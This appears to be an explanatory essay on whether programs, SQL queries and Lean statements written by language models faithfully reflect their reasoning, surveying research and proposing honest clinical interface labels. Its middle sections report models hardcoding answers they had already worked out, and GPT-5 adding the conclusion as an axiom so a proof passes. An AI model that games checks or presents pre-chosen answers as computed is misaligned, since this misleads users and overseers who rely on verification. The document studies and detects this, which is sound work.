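It can. Suppose a doctor and a nurse need to meet for an hour, starting at 9, 10 or 11 o'clock. The doctor is busy from 9 to 10, and the nurse is busy from 11 to 12. A language model might write this program:

```
doctor_busy = [9]
nurse_busy = [11]
for hour in [9, 10, 11]:
    if hour not in doctor_busy and hour not in nurse_busy:
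        print(hour)
```

It might also work out the time in its reasoning and then write this one:

```
print(10)
```

Both programs cause the output, since editing either one changes what Python prints. But only the longer program shows that 10 o'clock is the answer because neither person is busy then. If the nurse's appointment moves to 10 o'clock, a reader can change one number in the longer program and it will print 11. The short program has no such number because it contains nothing about the nurse.

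The same thing can happen with a database. The SQL query `SELECT 325` is valid and returns 325 whatever the patient's table contains. Execution guarantees that the answer follows from the query, but finding out where 325 came from requires looking at what the model did before it wrote the query.

### Solving the problem before writing the program

A formalizer is a language model that translates a problem into a program for a solver to run. Many now write a long reasoning trace before the program. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of the solver's work the models do in these traces.

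They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B on 100 problems from each of four datasets. The tasks were finding a free slot in several people's calendars, planning a day of meetings around a city, solving logic puzzles, and rearranging stacks of blocks. The models wrote some programs in Python, where they had to design the search themselves, and others in Z3 or PDDL, where a program only specifies what counts as a solution and separate software finds one. This gave 2,000 traces with programs.

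The Python and Z3 prompts told the models to let the program find the answer "rather than solving it yourself in prose". Even so, the model itself assigned, tested or ruled out parts of the answer in 85% of all traces, and it reached a complete answer in 77%. This work took up 24% of the reasoning tokens.

In one case, GPT-OSS had to schedule a half-hour meeting for Emily, Melissa and Frank, who did not want to meet after 9:30. In its trace, it checked their calendars and concluded that only 9:00 to 9:30 was possible. It then wrote a program that tried the possible start times one by one and found the same slot.

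Two earlier papers reported similar behaviour. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) found that formalizers sometimes reasoned like solvers and then hardcoded the solution. *CoRT* (2025) describes models that first work through complex calculations in text and use code only to verify the result.

### What the programs inherit

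Most programs did not use the answer in the trace. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163, or 9%, inherited at least part of it. Amonkar and colleagues distinguish programs by how they use the trace's answer:

| Kind of program | Number | Correct when the trace's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded: prints the answer without computing it | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Partly fixed: computes an answer but keeps some decisions from the trace | 88 | 1 of 13 |
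| Steered: searches, but in a way chosen to return the trace's answer | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Independent: searches under all the conditions | 1,628 | 27 of 84 |

A partly fixed program might calculate the times of several meetings but take the order of visits from the model's trace. A steered program might try every order but break ties in favour of the one the model had already worked out.

The zero for hardcoded programs is almost true by definition, because a program that copies a wrong answer is also wrong. The 32% for independent programs is more informative because it shows that a real search can correct the model's mistake. But in 37 of the 84 cases, the independent program printed the same wrong answer as the trace. If a model misreads the nurse's calendar, the mistake can enter both the reasoning and the program, even if the program copies nothing. Agreement between the two is therefore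 weaker evidence that the answer is right than agreement between two people who read the problem separately.

GPT-OSS wrote all 47 hardcoded programs, all in Python, and 40 of them were for planning meetings around a city. In one of these, the model had worked out when to leave Nob Hill and when to meet Robert at the Presidio, and the program printed this itinerary as four ready-made sentences.

### Why checking outputs doesn't help

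When the trace's answer was right, each kind of program was correct at least 93% of the time. All 26 hardcoded programs with a right answer passed, so checking only the outputs can't distinguish them from programs that search. Comparing the output with the trace doesn't help either, because independent programs printed the trace's exact answer in 88% of the cases the researchers could compare.

Someone has to read the programs or run them on different data to tell them apart. The altered tables that Pasupat and Liang used to expose spurious programs would also expose `SELECT 325`, because it returns 325 even after the dose changes.

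A hardcoded program accurately describes what Python did, but the model selected the answer earlier, and the only visible record of that computation is the reasoning trace, which may be unfaithful. With an independent program, it matters much less that the model had already found the answer, just as a proof can be sound even if its author guessed the theorem first. The program's output comes from the search, and a reader can check every condition the search uses.

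### How reliable are the labels?

No simple script can recognise solving in a text, so Amonkar and colleagues had another language model, Gemma 4, label the traces and programs. One of the researchers labelled 110 paragraphs without seeing Gemma's labels, and the two sets matched on 103. A trace counted as containing solving if Gemma flagged even one paragraph. A few mislabelled paragraphs can't explain the figure of 85%, though, because only 29 of the 1,699 flagged traces had less than 2% of their text flagged.

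The evidence that 9% of programs copy from the trace is weaker. A person checked Gemma's labels for 40 programs and agreed with 38, but had seen Gemma's evidence before deciding. Gemma had called only ten of the 40 independent. The person agreed with all ten, but there would be about a one-in-three chance of that even if Gemma missed copying in 10% of the programs it called independent. The true share of programs that copy would then be about 18%. Most programs still seem to search for themselves, but the exact share is uncertain.

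The study also leaves out the strongest closed models, because their makers release at most a summary of the reasoning.

### Hiding the values until the program runs

Amonkar and colleagues first tried warning the models not to solve the problem in their reasoning. Two versions of the warning each reduced the share of the reasoning trace spent on solving by about a quarter. The number of meeting plans that GPT-OSS hardcoded fell from 40 to 0 with the first version and to 1 with the second. But the number of its partly fixed programs for the same problems rose from 11 to 15 with the first version and fell only to 7 with the second. GPT-OSS had almost stopped printing finished plans, but some of its programs still followed an order of visits that it had chosen in the trace.

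A second method replaced the problem's values with placeholders. The question about the doctor and the nurse would become something like this:

> Find a time of length D1 between T3 and T1. Person1 is busy from T3 to T4, and Person2 is busy from T2 to T1.

The placeholders are numbered randomly, so T1 isn't necessarily earlier than T2. The real times are in a table that the program can read only when it runs.

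The model can't know whether T4 comes before T2, so it can't tell whether there is a gap between the two appointments, let alone that the gap starts at 10 o'clock. To get the right answer reliably, it has to write a program that finds the gap. With a warning, the model can still see the information it is asked not to use. Placeholders don't prevent every shortcut, because the model could guess and print whatever time T4 stands for. The researchers counted choices like this as solving.

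They tested placeholders with Qwen and GPT-OSS on the two scheduling datasets. The tokens spent on solving fell by 97%, from 2,820 per problem to 78. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, although the 95% confidence interval, from −0.5 to 5.9, includes zero. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS on planning meetings in Python, from 66% to 82%. For 13 of the 28 problems that it got right only with placeholders, the original program had inherited from the trace, so copying had probably caused some of the errors.

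Solving a problem first may not make the program better. When placeholders removed nearly all the solving, accuracy did not fall, at least on these two datasets. The crash rates in the main study might suggest some benefit, since programs crashed less often when the trace contained some solving (12%) than when it contained none (25%). One drawback of placeholders was that Qwen's reasoning became 54% longer. In the longest traces, the extra text was about making the program handle values hidden from the model, such as an appointment ending at 24:00.

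Placeholders work only if the values can be separated from the structure of the problem. They would not help with a logic puzzle with a clue such as "Ann lives to the left of the person with the cat." The puzzle is just as easy to solve with "Ann" and "cat" replaced, because the answer depends on how the clues fit together. Placeholders would not help much with a clinical note either, since the system has to read "325 mg" to recognise it as a dose.

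For a hospital database, however, the same protection should be simple to arrange. Developers could show the model the table's column names but not the patient's rows. The model then couldn't determine that `SELECT 325` gives the right answer. It could still write the spurious query for the largest dose, because writing that query doesn't require seeing the values.

### Faithful to the text or to the computation

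Researchers who study formal proofs often use "faithful" in a different sense from Jacovi and Goldberg. They call a formal statement faithful if it has the same meaning as the original text, however the model produced it. It is clearer to call such a statement "true to the text" and keep "faithful" for explanations that reflect the model's computation.

A logical form can be faithful to the model's computation without being true to the text, like the spurious query for the largest dose. The reverse is also possible, because a model that has already solved a problem can still translate it perfectly. Checking a translation therefore can't show how the model reached its answer, but it can show when a valid program or proof answers a different question from the one asked.

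### Do models distort a translation to make a proof succeed?

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. The computer checks that a proof follows from its axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. It doesn't check that the axioms match the problem's text. A model that writes both the axioms and the proof could add an axiom just to make the proof work.

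Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 do this in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* They count a mistranslation as gaming if it allows a proof that would have failed with an accurate translation. Each of their 303 problems gives English premises and a conclusion, and the model has to decide whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain.

When the models wrote the axioms and the proof in a single stage, gaming was rare. The researchers sometimes told them to prove a particular answer, right or wrong, and sometimes added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. The models still reported in 40% to 76% of cases that they could not prove the answer. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, examined 124 proofs of wrong answers and found a mistranslation in only 29. The hint may have made mistranslation more likely, since 17 of the 49 proofs written with it contained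 one, compared with 12 of the 75 written without it.

Kim and colleagues then split the task into two stages. In the first, the model translated the problem. In the second, it wrote a proof from that translation, which it was told not to change. GPT-5 still added new axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 additions that the judge classified, the new axiom was the conclusion itself, so the proof only restated the answer, as the program `print(10)` does.

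DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the translation in the second stage. Its errors came from mistranslating premises in the first stage. One problem that shows the difference has the premise that the US won more medals than any other country in Tokyo and the conclusion that it did so at the most recent summer Olympics.

A proof needs another rule connecting winning medals in a place with winning them at the event held there. GPT-5 translated the premise accurately, could not prove the conclusion, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It still answered "uncertain", so it did not present the proof as settling the question. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made the premise identical to the conclusion. Its reasoning included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". It answered "true", the expected answer.

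A simple comparison of the axioms before and after the second stage shows that GPT-5 changed them. DeepSeek-R1's error can't be detected this way because its axioms stayed the same, and the judge model also missed it.

The two-stage design may have encouraged GPT-5 to add axioms, because the second stage had no way to send a poor translation back. The additions also tended to come after failed proof attempts. The results therefore show what these two models, both now old, did when they were stuck, not how often models game the task in general.

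Developers can prevent the kind of change GPT-5 made. The system in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) freezes the statement to be proved and accepts only axioms on an approved list. A separate agent writes the statement, so the prover can't choose an easier one. But freezing a statement doesn't help if it was already wrong, as DeepSeek-R1's was.

### Detecting statements that don't match the text

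Lean rejects statements that break its rules, but a statement can follow them and still have the wrong meaning. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function f on a compact set reaches a maximum, meaning there is one point x where f(x) ≥ f(y) for every y in the set. If the translation swaps the order of "there is an x" and "for every y", it becomes "for every y there is an x with f(y) ≤ f(x)", which is always true because x can be y itself. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), 87.2% of one agent's translations met Lean's rules, but only 57.7% also passed a test of whether they matched the text.

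In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) look for mismatches by introducing errors on purpose. They change a valid step of reasoning, such as "a > b and b > c, so a > c", to an invalid one, such as "a > b and b > c, so c > a". An accurate translation of the invalid step must be false. If a prover can prove the translation, the system has silently corrected the error.

They tested eight systems on 12,784 pairs of steps. All four systems trained to translate into Lean often corrected errors silently. Goedel, the best of the four at translating valid steps, did this most often on the three harder datasets. The other four systems, general-purpose models including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it less often. In one example, Kimina, a translator, changed x from a real number to a whole number. That made the assumption 3<sup>x</sup> = 5 impossible, and any conclusion follows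 from an impossible assumption.

Silent correction is a serious problem if the translation is meant to find mistakes. *LeanSide* (2026) helps students write proofs. Experts judged that it had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. One cause was that Lean would not accept some of the students' errors as written, so the system fixed them to produce a statement that Lean would accept.

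Another test uses problems that have only one answer. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 12 candies shared among children who get 4 each. There must be 3 children, but the Lean statement required only that the answer divide 12. The prover could therefore prove both 3 and 6, which showed that the statement was wrong.

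This test flagged 225 statements, or 6.1% of those that three open translators produced. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the translator, it flagged statements for 11 of 626 problems, or 1.8%. Two judge models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, agreed that 187 of the 225 statements were wrong and that 17 were accurate. When Lin and colleagues told the judges that two answers had passed and asked why they had accepted these 17, both reversed their verdicts on all of them. The reversals are weak evidence that the statements were wrong, because the question hinted at the expected reply. The proofs that two answers passed are much stronger evidence, because each question has only one answer.

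These tests can catch some wrong translations but miss others. Cornish and colleagues point out that a system could pass theirs by translating every valid step as 0 = 0 and every invalid step as 0 = 1. The test by Lin and colleagues would miss a statement about the candies that allowed only the answer 6.

*FaithSieve* (2026) aims to catch a wider range of errors by having a language model compare each statement with the text. Among other things, the model scores whether the two involve the same objects and whether implications run in the same direction. The result depends on that model's judgement, which can be wrong in simple cases. In one of the problems Kim and colleagues studied, DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and the judge model did not detect the change.

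## What use is a logical form that may not be faithful?

A doctor asks, "What side effects has she had from amitriptyline?" The note reads "Takes amitriptyline for headaches. Now has blurred vision." The system answers "headaches", which is believable, since many drugs cause headaches. But it also prints this form:

`MedicationEvent (|medication|) given ConditionEvent (x) OR SymptomEvent (x)`

The word "given" indicates a question about why a patient takes a drug. A doctor who notices it has good reason to go back to the note, even if the model didn't use the form to choose "headaches". The form can serve as a warning without being faithful, as long as it looks wrong more often when the answer is wrong than when the answer is right.

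Some of these warnings will be false alarms, because the clinical network often gave a right answer with a wrong logical form. A correct form gives no warning, even if the answer is wrong. In this example, the correct form has "causes" instead of "given", and it would seem to confirm that headaches are a side effect.

### Comparing the form's result with the direct answer

If the facts are also in a database, the system can run the logical form on it and compare the result with the network's direct answer. How much this comparison helps depends on whether the two methods make the same mistakes. DECAF produces both answers, but it ranks them instead of treating disagreement as a warning.

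Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions both ways, and each way gets 200 wrong. If the errors are independent, both answers are right on 640 questions and both are wrong on 40 (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2). Suppose the wrong answers match on 10 of those 40. The two answers then agree on 650 questions, and the shared answer is right on 640 of them, or 98.5%. Before the comparison, the doctor could be only 80% confident in the direct answer.

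Now suppose that misleading wording causes most of the errors. On 150 questions, both methods misread the question in the same way and return the same wrong answer. On the other 850, each makes 50 independent errors. Both are right on about 753 questions and agree on about 904, so when they agree, they are right only 83% of the time.

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared misreadings | Only shared misreadings |
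|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the two agree | 650 | 904 | 1,000 |
| Shared answer is right | 98.5% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Wrong direct answers that disagreement exposes | 190 of 200 | 49 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Right direct answers that disagreement casts doubt on | 160 | 47 | 0 |

Both methods are 80% accurate in every column, so developers can't tell from accuracy alone how strongly the methods' agreement suggests that an answer is right. They would have to test both methods on questions with known answers and count how often the two agree on a wrong one.

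The comparison is also least informative when the form and the answer are closely connected. If the answer comes from running the form, there is no second answer to compare. If the model wrote the form to fit an answer it had already chosen, running the form will nearly always give that same answer. An unfaithful form can therefore be a better check than a faithful one, if the model produced it independently of the answer.

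Real checks can do much worse than independent ones would. In *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (Zhang, Roy and Yang, 2026), a language model wrote SQL for 305 difficult database questions and got 62 right. A second model wrote the answer it expected to each question and a small database that should produce that answer. The researchers then ran the original query on this database and compared the result with the expected answer. This check rejected 188 of the 243 wrong queries, but also 33 of the 62 correct ones. Of the 82 queries that passed, 27 were correct, so agreement raised the share of correct queries from 20% to 33%.

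Without a table, the system can still check whether the answer is the right kind of value. But this check would not catch the answer "headaches", because the forms with "causes" and "given" both take a condition or symptom as an answer.

### Accurate explanations without a claim of faithfulness

*QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-developed defence of explanations that may be unfaithful. It defines a structured explanation for answers that come from a single sentence of a text. One of its questions is "how many seats in university of michigan stadium", and the passage contains the sentence "Its official capacity is 107,601."

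The explanation has three parts, written ⟨s, e, a⟩. Here s is the sentence, a is the answer, and e lists the phrases in the question and the sentence that refer to the same thing, in this case "university of michigan stadium" and "Its". Replacing both phrases with X leaves a pattern that a reader can check:

> how many seats in X
>
> X's official capacity is ANSWER

This explanation connects the question to the text, which a logical form does not do. A reader who sees that "Its" refers to a different stadium knows that the answer is unsupported.

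Lamm and colleagues set four tasks for future systems. The first three require accurate explanations and range from a task that supplies the passage and the answer to one in which the system has to find both. For the fourth, they also require the explanations to be faithful but leave open how to measure this. They argue that accurate systems "may still have considerable utility" without being faithful.

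Lamm and colleagues call an explanation faithful if changing it changes the output accordingly. Otherwise they call it a rationale, which only appears to justify the output, and they acknowledge that their own systems produce rationales. One of these systems, much like the clinical network, predicts answers and explanations from shared vectors with no other link between them. Training on explanations raised the accuracy of its answers from 73.4% to 74.5%. This benefit was similar to the clinical network's, but Lamm and colleagues didn't present the explanation as the reason for the answer.

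They also tested whether such explanations help people. They showed 354 people questions, passages and answers, and told them that about half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer marked in the passage caught about 45% of the wrong ones. Highlighting the sentence that contained the answer raised this to 47%, and the full explanation, which also marked the matching phrases, raised it to 50%. The full explanation's effect was small but probably real.

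This test was also favourable because the researchers made the explanations by hand, to imitate a system that really reasons this way, and told participants that the system had used the highlighted information. The study doesn't show how well people would do with explanations from a system that ignores them.

### Can people tell whether a query is right?

In the HotpotQA user study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the sentences shown fitted the answer better. This may not hold for logical forms, because few people can read a database query.

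Berant, Deutch and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts*, tested whether paraphrases solve this problem. For the question "Greece held its last Olympics in what year?", software turned the query into "maximum value in column Year where Country is Greece" and highlighted the table cells involved. For each of 20 questions, thirty-five crowd workers saw explanations of seven candidate queries and had to mark the correct one, or "None" if all were wrong. They succeeded 78.4% of the time. Workers who saw only the raw queries could not identify the correct ones.

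A paraphrase can reveal errors that comparing answers would miss. One question asked for the last year in which a football team played in a certain league. The correct query and a spurious one both returned 2004. But the spurious query selected the earliest year among the rows with the highest value in a column about a cup competition, so a reader can reject its paraphrase immediately.

With the workers' help, the share of questions with a correct query rose from 37.1% to 44.6%. It could not have risen above 56%, because the remaining 44% of questions had no correct query among the seven. The highlights cut the average time for 20 questions from 24.7 to 16.2 minutes but didn't make workers more accurate.

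Berant and colleagues generated the paraphrases with a fixed grammar, so each one described what its query did. A language model asked to paraphrase a query might describe the user's question instead, which would hide a mistake in the query.

Another way to make queries readable is to split them into steps. *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering* (Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that writes a plan with steps such as "Select rows where opponents = 0", turns each step into SQL, and highlights the cells it uses. Thirty-two computer science students tried to predict from the explanation whether the system would call a statement true or false. They were right 93.0% of the time with the steps and 83.7% with a single SQL query. The students chose which kind of explanation to see, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

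Predicting a system's answer is also easier than judging whether the answer is correct. Nguyen and colleagues had only language models judge correctness. GPT-4o judged 72.9% of answers correctly with the steps and 56.0% with a single query.

Zhang and colleagues asked 20 students who had taken a database course to judge whether SQL queries for two questions about a large organisation's database were correct. When the students read the whole query, they caught the error in only 4 of 11 cases. When software split the query into blocks, each with its own sub-question, they caught it in 10 of 11. They accepted the correct queries in all six cases with each method. The study is small, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

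A language model wrote the sub-question for each block without seeing that block's SQL. This probably matters a great deal, because if the model had seen the SQL, it might have written a sub-question that matched the error.

The students who read whole queries knew SQL and were looking for mistakes, yet they missed most of them. People doing ordinary work may do no better. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 12 questions to each of 20 people who knew SQL. Half used a system that wrote the SQL for them, and half wrote it themselves. Those using the system took 31% less time per question but got 46% right, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Most of the wrong answers came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible table. Users' positive remarks while working did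 not reliably predict a right answer.

Better interfaces sometimes help. Ipeirotis and Zheng describe a study of *SQLucid* (2024), which lets users edit a step-by-step explanation of the query. Its users completed 85% of tasks correctly, compared with 56% and 67% for users of two earlier tools. But in another study they review, three interactive tools for finding and repairing errors were no better overall than editing the SQL directly.

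Many doctors don't know SQL. *Query Carefully* (2025) presents a system that takes questions about a cancer database and shows the SQL query, the resulting table and a short answer together. The paper warns that medical users without SQL training may misinterpret the results.

### Explanations and wrong medical advice

An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In a randomised experiment reported in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students each chose drugs for the patients in 15 written cases. All the students received advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73% of the time, but only some saw its explanations. The explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong, and they made the students more confident either way.

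Stating the system's uncertainty didn't solve the problem. Adding an explanation to wrong advice lowered accuracy by 6.6 points when the advice gave probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, and by 3.1 points when it named a single drug.

Citations may carry a similar risk. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer questions about skin disease, then look at a system's answer and sources and judge whether the sources supported that answer. The physicians could then revise their own answers, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

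The danger appears in the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. When no source seemed to support the system's answer, physicians kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23, even though they had just examined the sources. The comparison was not randomised, and the wrong answers with convincing sources may have been more tempting anyway.

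The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), a randomised experiment with 101 radiologists. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. They followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, did much worse, following GPT-4's first choice 80% of the time when both it and its justification were wrong.

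Some of the benefit came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect.

The user's experience seems to matter too. According to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, primary care clinicians who diagnosed skin disease were not misled by wrong AI advice and did best with a prediction alone, while people without medical training trusted a language model's explanations, whether right or wrong. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* adds that even the clinicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement.

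None of these experiments tested logical forms. A form is shorter than the explanations they used and contains no argument for the answer, so it may be less persuasive. But it looks like part of a database query, which may make doctors trust it more. The evidence is strong enough that developers should test how forms affect trust in wrong answers before showing forms to doctors.

### An honest label

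For a network like the one in the clinical study, "rationale" is the wrong label, and so is any wording with "because". Even "how the system understood your question" claims too much unless tests show that the answer depends on the same interpretation. In the amitriptyline example, an accurate label would be:

> Predicted reading of your question: why does she take amitriptyline?
>
> The system predicted its answer separately.

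The label fills in the drug's name, which the form leaves blank, and replaces "given" with ordinary words. Fixed rules should generate this wording, as they did the paraphrases in the study by Berant and colleagues, so that it can't shift towards what the doctor asked.

If the system also runs the logical form, it should prominently display any disagreement between the result and the neural model's answer. When the two agree, it could report that a query for the latest dose also returned 325 mg, but it shouldn't add a tick or the word "verified" unless developers have measured how often both are wrong together.

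The interface could also show the predicted reading first and reveal the answer only after the doctor confirms the reading, so that the answer doesn't influence the doctor's judgment. If the reading is wrong, the interface should prompt the doctor to reword the question. It shouldn't offer a button for editing the logical form, because editing it would not change the answer.
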